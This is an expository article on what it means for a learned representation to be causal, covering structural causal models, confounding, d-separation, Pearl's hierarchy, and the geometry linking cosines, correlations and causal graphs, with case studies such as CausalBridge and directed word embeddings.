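# When a Learned Representation Is Causal and Not Merely Correlated with Causal Variables

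## Correlation, causation and three meanings of a causal representation

In machine learning, a representation is a vector or set of numbers that a learned model computes from its input or assigns to a variable or concept. For example, a neural network that classifies photographs turns the pixels into successive lists of intermediate numbers before it outputs a label. Training adjusts the network until its labels are accurate, and the intermediate numbers end up being whatever helps with that. Researchers often find that some of these numbers rise and fall with things people have names for, such as the position of an object or the sentiment of a sentence. A causal representation should, roughly, capture the quantities that make things happen, not just quantities correlated with them. But "causal" has at least three meanings in this context, and a representation can be causal in one sense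 without being causal in the others.

Suppose a town closes its bridge when heavy rain raises the river. A network learns to predict from street-camera pictures whether the bridge is closed, and one of its internal numbers rises with the count of open umbrellas in the picture. That number will correlate with closures, perhaps strongly, but umbrellas don't close the bridge. If everyone in the street folded theirs, the river would be just as high. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) introduces causation with nearly the same example: open umbrellas suggest that it is raining, but closing them does not stop the rain.

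### Structural causal models and interventions

The river level and the umbrella count might predict closures about equally well, so the difference between them has to lie somewhere other than in prediction. Structural causal models are the usual way of saying where. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, build such a model from four ingredients: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables that the model explains; one function per explained variable, which gives its value from its direct causes and some of the background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. For the town, write $R$ for rain, $L$ for river level, $C$ for closure and $W$ for the number of open umbrellas. The functions are

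$$R := U_R, \qquad L := f_L(R, U_L), \qquad C := f_C(L, U_C), \qquad W := f_W(R, U_W).$$

The $U$ terms are noise, such as snowmelt in the hills, a nervous duty officer at the bridge, or people who left their umbrellas at home. The sign := marks a one-way assignment, so rain sets the river level but not the reverse. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause (a "parent") to its effect turns the equations into a directed graph, here $R \to L \to C$ with a side branch $R \to W$.

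An intervention changes one of these assignments and leaves the others unchanged. If engineers keep the river low with an upstream dam, they replace the equation for $L$ with $L := \text{low}$. It still rains and people still put up umbrellas, but the bridge stays open. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this intervention as $do(L = \text{low})$. On the graph, it removes the arrows that point into $L$. Setting a variable to a constant is a "hard" intervention. A "soft" intervention modifies the function or the noise, as when engineers dredge the riverbed so that the same rain raises the water less. A randomised drug trial is also an intervention, because random assignment replaces whatever normally decides who takes the drug.

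The probability that the bridge is closed given many umbrellas, $P(C = \text{closed} \mid W = \text{many})$, is high because many umbrellas indicate rain. But $P(C = \text{closed} \mid do(W = \text{many}))$ equals $P(C = \text{closed})$, the ordinary rate of closures, because no chain of arrows leads from the umbrellas to the bridge. For the river level, observing a value and setting it give the same probability of closure in this graph.

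The distinction matters even to someone who only wants predictions. If the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution splits into one factor per mechanism:

$$P(R, L, C, W) = P(R)\,P(L \mid R)\,P(C \mid L)\,P(W \mid R).$$

When the council hands out free umbrellas one sunny morning, only $P(W \mid R)$ changes. A predictor that relies on the river level still works, but one that relies on umbrellas wrongly predicts a flood. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The spread of altitudes differs between the two countries, but the distribution of temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both, since it reflects the physics. Factoring the data in the wrong direction, as altitude given temperature, loses this stability. They call the general expectation that small changes in the world affect only a few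 causal factors the "sparse mechanism shift" hypothesis. This is an assumption about the world that the mathematics does not guarantee.

### Confounding

Rain is a confounder, a common cause that makes umbrellas and closures correlated. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach generalized this idea into the principle that if two quantities are statistically dependent, some variable influences both and accounts for the dependence. That variable may be one of the two quantities. In the standard example, stork numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or something like economic development might drive both. Data on storks and births alone fit all three explanations equally well.

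Confounding can reverse the sign of a real effect, as well as create a correlation where there is no effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an imaginary population in which one patient in four has a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients develop hypertension, and doctors give a certain drug mostly to patients with hypertension. Among patients who take the drug, all the resistant ones survive and all the others die. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive and 32% of untreated ones, so the drug appears to help. But if everybody took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The average treatment effect, meaning the mean change in an outcome when a treatment is set to one value instead of another, is therefore minus 15 percentage points, against a raw difference of plus 42. A model trained on those records to predict survival would be right to give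 the drug a positive weight, but patients would die if doctors prescribed the drug more widely because they took that weight to be its effect.

### Conditional independence and d-separation

Interventions are often expensive or impossible, so it matters how much of the causal graph can be inferred from observational data. The main evidence is conditional independence, which means that two variables carry no information about each other once a third set of variables is known. For example, the number of umbrellas helps predict whether the bridge is closed, but it adds nothing once the river gauge reading is known.

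A rule called d-separation predicts such independences from the graph alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines it using the paths between two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point, and a set $Z$ of variables whose values are known. A variable on a path is a "collider" if the arrows on both sides point into it. $Z$ blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider in $Z$, or a collider such that neither it nor anything downstream of it is in $Z$. If $Z$ blocks every path, the two variables are d-separated and must be independent given $Z$, provided the noise terms are independent. The only path from umbrellas to closures is $W \leftarrow R \to L \to C$, and knowing either the rain or the river level blocks it.

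Suppose roadworks also close the bridge. Roadworks and the river's height are unrelated, and over the whole year they are uncorrelated. Among the days when the bridge was closed, however, they are correlated, because if there were no roadworks, the river was probably high. The closure is a collider, an effect shared by two causes, and conditioning on it makes the unrelated causes dependent. This is why "control for everything available" is bad advice.

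The rule guarantees independences but not dependences. If rain made closures more likely through the river and less likely by exactly the same amount through some other route, rain and closures would look unrelated. Researchers usually assume that such exact cancellations don't occur, an assumption called faithfulness. In linear models, only a vanishingly small share of parameter settings violates it, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a methodological principle rather than a truth about causation.

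Two further failures matter for learned representations because both come from a bad choice of variables. If the gauge reads only "high" or "low", umbrellas still carry some information about the exact level, so the expected independence fails even though the graph is correct. If $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are unrelated, the sums $X + Y$ and $Y + Z$ are still correlated because both include $Y$, even though there is no causal link between the sums. A trained network can produce coordinates like these. A representation is called entangled when one coordinate mixes several underlying variables.

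Even perfect variables and unlimited observational data may not show which variable causes which. The chain $R \to L \to C$, the reversed chain $R \leftarrow L \leftarrow C$ and the fork $R \leftarrow L \to C$ all imply only that rain and closures are independent given the river level. The daily records therefore cannot rule out the reversed chain, in which closing bridges raises rivers and high rivers make it rain. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no variables in a row, each copying its neighbour except for an occasional random flip. One model copies from left to right and the other from right to left, and the two generate identical data. If the flips happen 10% of the time, forcing the leftmost variable to 1 makes the rightmost one 1 in 82% of cases under the first model, but leaves that figure at 50% under the second.

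We can favor the sensible theory about bridges because of knowledge from outside the table, such as the fact that the rain comes first. A known time order, no hidden common causes and a few milder assumptions are together enough to determine the graph. Some assumptions about the shape of the equations are also enough, for example that the functions are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve.

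### Pearl's three levels

Pearl's hierarchy sorts questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them. Questions of association concern what we can infer from an observation, such as how likely a bridge closure is given that the street is full of umbrellas. Questions of intervention concern what an action would do, such as how likely a closure would be if engineers held the river low. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, such as whether the bridge that closed last Tuesday would have stayed open if the river had been a metre lower that day. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, describe each level as requiring more detailed information than the one below.

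The two copying models produce the same data but respond differently to intervention, so associations alone do not determine the effects of interventions. Those effects, in turn, do not determine counterfactuals, as an example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows. In a trial, half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones. In one possible world, the treatment is inert and each patient's recovery depends on a hidden coin. In another, patients whose coin shows heads recover only if treated, and patients whose coin shows tails recover only if untreated. A treated patient who did not recover would also not have recovered without treatment in the first world, but would have recovered without it in the second. No experiment on the population can distinguish the two worlds, because nobody can rerun the same patient untreated. Answering the counterfactual question requires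 the structural equations, or at least some of their properties, as the short note *3 layer causal hierarchy* also states.

Such cases are typical. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the Causal Hierarchy Theorem: for almost every structural causal model, there is another model that agrees with it on all the facts at one level and disagrees at the next. "Almost every" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one. If one variable copies another without noise, for example, experiments do determine the counterfactuals. The theorem limits only what data can establish on their own. Data combined with an assumed causal graph often do yield the effect of an intervention nobody has performed, and much of causal inference consists of working out when.

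The same three levels apply inside a neural network, where the variables are its activations, the numbers it computes internally. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a language model that refuses some requests. If the model's activations predict refusal, this shows only that refusal can be decoded from them. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, they have an effect under the conditions tested, but this does not show that they are *the* refusal mechanism. The counterfactual question is whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a specific prompt that it did not refuse.

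Joshi and colleagues also checked whether published wording respects these distinctions. They annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and found that roughly half could be read as asserting more than the method supports. That figure depends on judgement, since the annotators had to assign everyday verbs to levels and counted "encodes" as potentially counterfactual. A reader who takes "encodes" to mean only "allows one to decode" would get a lower figure. Joshi and colleagues attribute the pattern to unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

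### Where the variables come from

All of this assumes that $R$, $L$ and $C$ are already given. In hydrology they are, because a rain gauge, a river gauge and a logbook at the bridge record them. A street camera records only pixels. No single pixel is the river level, and asking what would happen if one pixel turned grey is not a useful causal question.

Schölkopf and colleagues made this observation the starting point of a research programme. They noted that most work on causality assumes the causal variables are given, while most machine learning starts from raw data in which they are not. They called the missing step causal representation learning, "the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations". In their set-up, causal variables $S_1, \ldots, S_n$ follow a structural causal model, and an unknown function $G$ turns them into the observation, $X = G(S_1, \ldots,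 S_n)$. The learner observes only $X$ and has to recover the causal variables from it. One clue is that changes in the causal variables tend to be sparse. When a finger moves and a cube falls, two causal variables change but a great many pixels do, so a description in which few things change is a better candidate for the causal one.

Earlier work on "disentangled" representations had a similar aim, but much of it looked for factors that vary independently of one another, which amounts to assuming a causal graph with no arrows. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that a good representation should keep forks and knives separate even though they tend to appear together. It should also separate rain from river level, which are strongly dependent because one causes the other.

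Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, use one formula to show how causal representation learning differs from ordinary representation learning. Training minimises the average of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\Omega$, where the first term penalises losing information that a task needs and the second penalises departures from a chosen structure. Ordinary methods focus on the task term and add at most a generic constraint such as sparsity. Causal methods use an $\Omega$ that favours causal structure, for example by requiring that coordinates not downstream of an intervention stay the same before and after it. In experiments on the CausalVerse benchmark, they found that how well such constraints worked depended strongly on the task they were paired with, so the causal term is not enough by itself.

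### Three questions under one word

In one sense, a representation is causal if it captures causal variables in the world. For the camera network, this means that some coordinate, or group of coordinates, represents the river level, changing when the river level changes but not when only the umbrellas do. The coordinate itself need not cause bridge closures. The causal variable is the river level, and overwriting even a perfect internal copy of it would not change the river. Whether a variable is causal also depends on the effect in question, since umbrellas keep coats dry but do not cause bridges to close.

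Whether the relations among several representations mirror a causal graph is a separate question. Someone could assign a vector each to rain, river level and closures, and choose the vectors so that their angles, or the independences among their coordinates, match $R \to L \to C$. Only the vectors as a group can have this property. They can have it even if no network uses them, since a person could work them out by hand.

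A representation can also be causal in the sense that it affects the network's own output. We can test this by overwriting some of the network's activations and checking whether its prediction changes. The umbrella coordinate may well be causal in this sense. If setting it to zero changes the prediction from "closed" to "open", it is a cause of the prediction, even though the umbrellas themselves have no effect on the bridge. Conversely, a network might contain an accurate river-level coordinate that a probe (a simple model trained to predict a concept from activations) can easily read out, but that the later layers don't use.

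*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes these separations in its notation. It uses different symbols for the true factors that generate a network's input, the features that a separate tool extracts from the network's activations, and the human concepts that a researcher computes from blocks of those features. It models the features and the concepts with separate structural causal models and does not assume that the concepts coincide with the true factors.

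The conditions that researchers have proposed for calling a representation causal answer different questions among these three:

- The cosine similarity of two variables' vectors (their inner product divided by their lengths, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones) should match the correlation between the variables, and the geometry should reflect the independences in the causal graph.
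- The coordinates should show the conditional independences that d-separation predicts.
- Each coordinate or block of coordinates should correspond to one true causal variable or group of them, with the data and assumptions ruling out all but a stated set of alternatives, a property known as identifiability.
- The representation should keep the information needed to predict the effect of a treatment, whatever else it discards.
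- Changing the representation inside the network should change the network's output in the way that a change in the concept would.
- A causal model over the representation should correctly predict what happens under interventions, which is called interventional validity and requires a prior decision about which actions count as interventions.

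## Vectors whose angles match correlations and a causal graph

A correlation is already a cosine, so it is less strange than it sounds to ask that the angles between vectors match the correlations between variables. Suppose the town measures 2, 4, 6 and 8 mm of rain on four days, and river levels of 1, 3, 2 and 4 metres. Subtracting each average leaves the lists $x = (-3, -1, 1, 3)$ and $y = (-1.5, 0.5, -0.5, 1.5)$. To get the usual correlation coefficient, multiply the two lists day by day, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the lists:

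$$r = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}} = \frac{8}{\sqrt{20}\,\sqrt{5}} = 0.8.$$

This is also the formula for cosine similarity. Each variable is a vector with one coordinate per day, and the correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is about 37 degrees here. Uncorrelated variables have perpendicular vectors.

The cosine can differ from the correlation if the averages are not subtracted first. For the raw lists, it is 0.97. River levels of 3, 1, 1 and 3 metres would be uncorrelated with the rain, but the raw lists would still have a cosine of 0.82, because all the rainfall and river values are positive. Like the correlation coefficient, the angle reflects only straight-line dependence, so two variables can be perpendicular even when one fully determines the other.

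### Partial correlation as an angle

The same geometry works for conditioning. Let $C$ now stand for the number of hours per day that the bridge is closed, and measure every variable in standard deviations from its average. Suppose the chain $R \to L \to C$ has the equations

$$L := 0.8\,R + 0.6\,N_L, \qquad C := 0.5\,L + 0.87\,N_C,$$

where the noise terms $N_L$ and $N_C$ are independent of the rain and of each other. (The factors 0.6 and 0.87 keep the variances at 1.) Rain and river level correlate at 0.8, and river level and closures at 0.5. Rain affects closures only through the river, so the coefficients multiply, and rain and closures correlate at 0.4.

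A partial correlation is the correlation left between two variables after the linear influence of others is removed. To compute it for rain and closures given the river level, predict each of the two from the river level with the best straight line, and correlate the prediction errors, or residuals. In the vector picture, the residual is what remains of a vector after subtracting its projection onto the vector for $L$. The partial correlation is the cosine between the two remainders, and it depends only on the three original cosines:

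$$r_{RC\cdot L} = \frac{r_{RC} - r_{RL}\,r_{LC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{RL}^2)(1 - r_{LC}^2)}} = \frac{0.4 - 0.8 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.75}} = 0.$$

The example fits in three dimensions, with one axis each for rain and the two noise terms. Rain is $(1, 0, 0)$, river level is $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and closures are $(0.4, 0.3, 0.87)$. Subtracting the projections onto the river level vector leaves $(0.36, -0.48, 0)$ for rain and $(0, 0, 0.87)$ for closures. The original rain and closures vectors are about 66 degrees apart, but the remainders are perpendicular, as d-separation predicts for a chain once the middle variable is known.

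A common effect behaves the other way round. Suppose that in another town the river level and the amount of roadworks each correlate at 0.6 with hours of closure and are uncorrelated with each other. Their vectors are perpendicular. After conditioning on closures, the formula gives

$$\frac{0 - 0.6 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.64}} = -0.5625,$$

an angle of about 124 degrees. So a right angle between two vectors does not tell us whether the variables are independent in every context, and vectors that reflect a causal graph need the right angles between residuals as well as between the vectors themselves.

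For variables with a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, a partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence, so every independence that d-separation predicts corresponds to a right angle. For other distributions, zero partial correlation can occur without conditional independence, and vice versa.

### The table of all cosines

Writing the cosines for the chain in a table, in the order rain, river level, closures, gives

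$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.4 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A Gram matrix is a table of the inner products of a set of vectors. If the vectors have length 1, the inner products are the cosines of the angles between them. If the vectors are also centred data, the table is the correlation matrix.

Every correlation matrix is the Gram matrix of some set of unit vectors, which is unique up to rotating or reflecting all the vectors together. With enough dimensions, freely chosen vectors can therefore match the correlations perfectly. The vector for umbrellas would make a modest angle with the vector for closures, because the two variables are substantially correlated. A match is informative only when something else constrains the vectors, for example when a network learned them for another purpose. Because rotating all the vectors together preserves their angles, no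 single coordinate has a meaning of its own.

Some tables of cosines cannot be matched by any set of vectors. If rain and river level had a cosine of 0.9, and river level and closures did too, each pair would be about 26 degrees apart. Rain and closures would then be at most about 52 degrees apart, so their cosine would be at least 0.62 and could not be 0.

We can also go from vectors back to variables. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap*, start with any set of vectors $e_v$, draw a random vector $Z$ whose coordinates are independent standard Gaussians, and define $X_v$ as the inner product of $e_v$ and $Z$. The covariances of these artificial variables are the inner products of the vectors. Zhang and colleagues prove that the partial correlation of $X_a$ and $X_b$ given a set $S$ is the cosine between what remains of $e_a$ and $e_b$ after projecting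 out the vectors in $S$ (as long as the vectors in $S$ are linearly independent and something does remain). The information that $X_a$ and $X_b$ share given $S$ is then

$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 - \cos^2\right),$$

with the same cosine inside. So any collection of vectors has its own pattern of dependences and conditional independences. Whether that pattern resembles the one in the world is a separate matter, and the same goes for the directions that stand for concepts inside a language model, whose cosines need not be correlations of anything.

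### Solving for vectors from a graph

Zhang and colleagues use this geometry to guess the names of unlabelled measurements. Their system, CausalBridge, takes a table of measurements in which only some columns have names. One test case is a log of a car drive with twelve numeric channels, some from the CAN bus, the network on which the car's controllers exchange messages. The experimenters hid the names of six channels.

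CausalBridge first runs a causal discovery algorithm on the numerical data to get a directed graph. For questionnaires, it uses an algorithm that can also add hidden variables, such as an interest that influences the answers to several questions. It then assigns each variable in the graph a vector in the space of a text encoder, a network that turns phrases into vectors and gives phrases with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions. These vectors are therefore neither columns of data, as in the rain example, nor activations of a network that processes the measurements. A variable whose name is known gets the vector of that name, which stays fixed as an "anchor". An optimizer searches for the other vectors, and a language model turns each result into words. In one drive, the discovered graph placed an unnamed channel between the vertical acceleration and the pitch rate (how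 fast the car's nose tips up or down), and CausalBridge correctly named it "longitudinal acceleration".

The method assumes that similarity of meaning can stand in for statistical dependence, which is not exactly true. The encoder's vector for an antonym is not the original vector reversed, so the method can't simply turn a correlation of −0.8 into a cosine of −0.8. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to map a phrase to its opposite, and CausalBridge uses that network wherever a cause and its effect are negatively correlated.

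The optimizer tries to satisfy four conditions at once:

- The vector of each effect should be close to a combination of the vectors of its direct causes.
- If the graph makes two variables independent without any conditioning, their cosine should equal the dependence measured in the data. Correlations too small to tell from noise count as zero, so a pair that is independent in both the graph and the data should be perpendicular.
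- If two variables are strongly dependent, the size of their cosine should be at least half of the measured dependence. There is no upper limit.
- If both variables have direct causes in the graph, the cosine between what remains of their vectors, after subtracting the part their causes account for, should match the dependence that remains in the data after a similar subtraction.

The objective adds up the violations:

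$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_v \lVert r_v \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \overline{\left(\cos(e_a, e_b) - \rho_{ab}\right)^2} + \lambda_2 \overline{\left[\kappa|\rho_{ab}| - |\cos(e_a, e_b)|\right]_+^2} + \lambda_3 \overline{\left(\cos(r_a, r_b) - \rho_{ab\cdot\text{pa}}\right)^2} + \mathcal{R}.$$

The bars stand for averages over the pairs to which each condition applies, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The residual $r_v$ is the vector of $v$ minus the contribution from its parents. The dependence $\rho_{ab}$ is the distance correlation, which also detects curved relationships, with the sign of the ordinary correlation. $\rho_{ab\cdot\text{pa}}$ is the same measure applied to the residuals of the data. Zhang and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.5 and the three weights to 0.3, 0.3 and 1, and a small trained network adjusts the balance for each variable. Many sets of vectors fit the conditions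 about equally well, so the last term, $\mathcal{R}$, favours vectors that have unit length, are close to English phrases and, for an unnamed variable, are close to the named variables with which it correlates most.

### When an exact solution exists

Without $\mathcal{R}$, the objective is zero exactly when all the conditions hold, but often no vectors achieve this. Zhang and colleagues prove two necessary requirements for such a perfect fit. The first is that variables in the data show no remaining dependence once their parents are accounted for. A perfect fit makes every residual vector zero, and Zhang and colleagues define the cosine of a zero vector as 0, so the target must also be 0. A hidden common cause missing from the graph would violate this requirement.

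Second, the constraints on the cosines must be compatible with the anchors. Suppose the names of two variables are near-synonyms, with a cosine of 0.95, and an unnamed variable is independent of one but correlates at 0.8 with the other. Its vector must be perpendicular to the first anchor, which limits its cosine with the second to $\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 0.31$. But the lower bound is 0.4, so no vector satisfies both constraints. The conflict arises because the two names are more similar than the quantities they describe. To reduce such conflicts, Zhang and colleagues first adjusted the text encoder on the same kinds of relations from other questionnaires and simulated machines.

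Even when an exact solution exists, its angles may not match the correlations. Take the chain from rain to river level to closures, with only rain named. Before training, the function that builds an effect's vector from its cause's vector merely rescales it. A perfect fit then puts all three vectors on one line, with cosines of 1 instead of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. The lower bounds allow this, and the residuals are all zero. In the data, the residual of river level has length 0.6 because other causes, such as snowmelt, also affect it. The first term of the objective penalises the part of a variable that its causes don't explain. Training adds a correction that can turn the vector, and the other terms discourage putting all the vectors on one line, so real solutions are compromises between the terms. Even so, these vectors match the graph in a looser sense than the Gram matrix of real data does.

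### How well the names come out

Zhang and colleagues tested CausalBridge on six simulated robot arms, three logs from real robots, ten drives of one car and five psychological or social questionnaires. They hid 20 to 90% of the names and measured how often the name CausalBridge wrote was closer to the true name than to any other name from the same machine or questionnaire. The table gives this percentage for CausalBridge, using graphs it discovered itself, and then for the best of five other naming methods.

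| Variables | 20% hidden | 50% hidden | 75% hidden | 90% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arms | 8.3 / 8.3 | 14.0 / 5.8 | 13.7 / 2.7 | 4.6 / 3.2 |
| Real robot logs | 41.7 / 16.7 | 29.6 / 11.1 | 19.5 / 7.3 | 12.0 / 12.0 |
| Car channels | 80.0 / 0.0 | 36.7 / 16.7 | 24.4 / 7.8 | 21.8 / 11.8 |
| Questionnaire items | 12.1 / 7.9 | 9.8 / 6.2 | 5.9 / 3.5 | 2.8 / 2.1 |
| Hidden variables behind the items | 54.0 / 36.9 | 48.6 / 31.5 | 38.6 / 20.4 | 24.0 / 14.2 |

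When half the car's channel names were hidden, CausalBridge got 22 of 60 right and the best alternative got 10. The other methods often gave one name to several channels. One method labeled longitudinal acceleration and three other channels "front left wheel speed". CausalBridge has a milder form of this problem. The speed channels correlate perfectly on a straight drive, so they can't be distinguished from the data, and CausalBridge gave two of the three unnamed speed channels the same name.

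It is less clear how much of this success is due to causal structure. On the simulated arms, where the true graph comes from the simulator's physics, the discovered graphs had about as many edges as the true ones but shared only about a quarter of them. For the Panda arm, the algorithm found 148 edges, of which 29 were among the 113 true ones. On the car, a graph based on standard vehicle dynamics has nine edges. The algorithm found between one and six per drive, at most two of them among the nine, and never found an edge from the vehicle's speed to the speed of a wheel. Yet with half the names hidden, CausalBridge did better on the car with its own graphs (36.7%) than with the documented one (30.0%). Zhang and colleagues take results like this to mean that the system can discover the structure it needs, but the results could equally mean that good names do not require correct edges.

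Other results suggest that the edges matter somewhat. Using the true graph for the simulated arms raised the rate from 14.0% to 19.8% at the same level of hiding. Including edges known from physics in the discovery step raised the rate for the car from 36.7% to 48.3%.

CausalBridge also uses plain correlation in several ways. The term $\mathcal{R}$ pulls each unnamed measured variable towards its most correlated named neighbours, the language model receives an average of those neighbours' vectors, and its prompt lists them in words. The ablations remove the vector input, the line of evidence in the prompt and a small adjustment to the language model, one at a time. Removing the vector input hurt most overall and cut the rate on the car from 36.7% to 16.7% with half the names hidden. But that input includes both the solved vector and the neighbours' average, and no ablation removes the cosine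 conditions alone. On the questionnaires' hidden variables, an unmodified language model given the published graph and the evidence as text scored 41.9%, about the same as CausalBridge with the same graph (41.5%).

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version closer to the exact identity between partial correlation and angle, which compares each pair of vectors after projecting out the parents of both variables. The names were about as accurate as before. The experiments therefore support using the whole system to name variables more than they support any particular condition on the angles. All the true names were also known in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest applying the method to features inside neural networks, but have not done so.

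### What a symmetric similarity cannot record

The cosine of $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of $b$ and $a$, while causation has a direction. To see what is lost, keep the chain's coefficients but reverse the first arrow, so that the river level is a common cause of rain and closures:

$$R := 0.8\,L + 0.6\,N_R, \qquad C := 0.5\,L + 0.87\,N_C.$$

The correlations are the same as before, although rain and closures now correlate at $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ because they share a cause. The effects of an intervention are quite different:

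| Graph | Cosine of $R, L$ | Cosine of $L, C$ | Cosine of $R, C$ | Change in $C$ when someone raises $R$ by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R \to L \to C$ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $R \leftarrow L \to C$ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| $R \leftarrow L \leftarrow C$ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the noise is Gaussian, the Gram matrix determines the whole joint distribution of the standardised variables, so no calculation on the angles can distinguish the three rows. Residual cosines don't help, since they are functions of the Gram matrix. Angles can still rule out some graphs. If rain and river level were independent causes of closures, their vectors would be perpendicular, and they are not.

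Angles can reflect the effect of an experiment only if the experiment supplies new data. If rain were set at random each day, with the same spread as before, the cosines in the chain would stay at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. In the graph where the river level is the common cause, rain would become perpendicular to both other variables, leaving 0.5 as the only nonzero cosine. Comparing the Gram matrices from before and after the intervention would therefore distinguish the two graphs.

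CausalBridge has directed arrows in its graph, and the first term of its objective builds effects from causes rather than the reverse. One might expect the finished vectors to show the direction. But consider a single arrow between two vectors of length 1, with the function in its simple rescaling form. The penalty for building $L$ from $R$ is

$$\lVert e_L - 0.8\,e_R \rVert^2 = 1.64 - 1.6\cos(e_L, e_R),$$

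and the penalty for building $R$ from $L$ is exactly the same. Only the trained correction, or a variable with several causes, can make a difference. CausalBridge conveys direction more plainly through the prompt, which lists each neighbour of the unnamed variable as a cause or an effect.

### Embeddings with a directed distance

An earlier proposal replaced the cosine with a distance that depends on the order of its arguments. Balashankar and Subramanian (2021), in *Learning Faithful Representations of Causal Graphs*, wanted word vectors for questions such as "What causes nosebleed?". Words can be similar because they are synonyms or belong to the same topic, and a symmetric measure can't show which of two related words is the cause. They started from large collections of cause-effect pairs, including 815,233 pairs mined from news articles and Wikipedia and about 200,000 links between 80,000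 concepts mined from web pages.

They call an embedding faithful to such a graph if it meets three conditions. (This sense of "faithful" is unrelated to the one that means no exact cancellations.) A single distance threshold should separate direct effects from everything else, the vectors should be spread evenly through the space, and the embedding should preserve the order of graph distances, so that if $x$ is fewer arrows from $y$ than $w$ is from $z$, the vector for $x$ is also closer to the vector for $y$ than the vector for $w$ is to the vector for $z$. Graph distance is the number of arrows on the shortest directed path, or a very large number if there is no path. "Rain" should therefore be near "flood", but "flood" should be far from "rain".

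For two single words $u$ and $v$ with vectors $f(u)$ and $f(v)$, their directed distance is

$$d = \sum_j f_j(v) - \sum_j f_j(u), \qquad \text{distance from } u \text{ to } v = \begin{cases} d & \text{if } d > 0, \\ 10^{-d} - 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the coordinates of "rain" add up to 1 and those of "flood" add up to 2, the distance from rain to flood is 1, and the distance from flood to rain is $10^1 - 1 = 9$. Balashankar and Subramanian fine-tuned two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to predict whether a link exists, with a penalty for violating the three conditions.

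On the first graph, the tuned RoBERTa model's directed distances had a correlation of 0.81 with distances in the graph, and its cosine distances had a correlation of 0.67. On the second graph, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.43. In a test on causal questions from Yahoo! Answers, the tuned model's top-ranked answer was right 41.1% of the time, compared with 37.3% for an older method and 38.7% for a RoBERTa model trained only to predict links. The older method and the link-only model ranked answers by cosine similarity, so the comparison changes both the training and the distance measure.

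To encode direction, the formula makes the distance between two single words depend only on the sum of each vector's coordinates. This places all words on one line, ordered from causes to effects, but many pairs in a causal graph have no order. Suppose the river level has two effects, each one arrow away. If the river level has a sum of 1, both effects have a sum of 2, and the distance between them is 0. Yet no directed path connects them in the graph, so they should be as far apart as any two nodes. Changing one of the sums only places one effect before the other. The conditions therefore can't be met exactly even for this graph of three one-word nodes, and training can only reduce the violations. Phrases of several words have a little more freedom, because the formula takes the minimum over pairs of words.

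The mined graphs also consist of causal statements that people wrote down. Human checkers found over 96% of a sample of causal links mined from the web to be valid, but nobody tested the links by intervening. Vectors that match such a graph perfectly would reflect what people have written about causes.

### Why independence is the wrong target

Researchers have also used cosines to train representations whose coordinates are uncorrelated, on the theory that causal factors should be independent. Lv, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Causality Inspired Representation Learning for Domain Generalization*, did this for image classifiers that have to work on a new style of picture. For example, a network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons is tested on sketches. Lv and colleagues assume that each picture mixes causal factors, such as an animal's shape, with non-causal ones, such as the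 drawing style.

Their method makes a second version of each picture by blending in low-level statistics from another picture, which changes the style but largely keeps the shapes. The network computes $N$ numbers for every picture. Over a batch of pictures, each of these coordinates becomes a column of numbers, which the method standardises. It then computes $M_{ij}$, the cosine between column $i$ for the original pictures and column $j$ for the altered ones. Because the columns are centred, $M_{ij}$ is exactly a correlation. Training adds the penalty

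$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert M - I \rVert_F^2,$$

which is half the sum of squared differences between $M$ and a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The ones ask each coordinate to stay the same when the style changes, which is a sensible requirement. The zeros ask different coordinates to be uncorrelated.

Lv and colleagues base the second demand on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that changing one mechanism does not change the others. But independent mechanisms can produce strongly dependent variables, such as rain and river level. Their factorisation of the causal factors, $\prod_i P(s_i \mid PA_i)$, gives each factor $s_i$ parents $PA_i$, which allows one factor to depend on another. They treat the factors jointly as the root of their graph, but this does not make the factors independent of one another.

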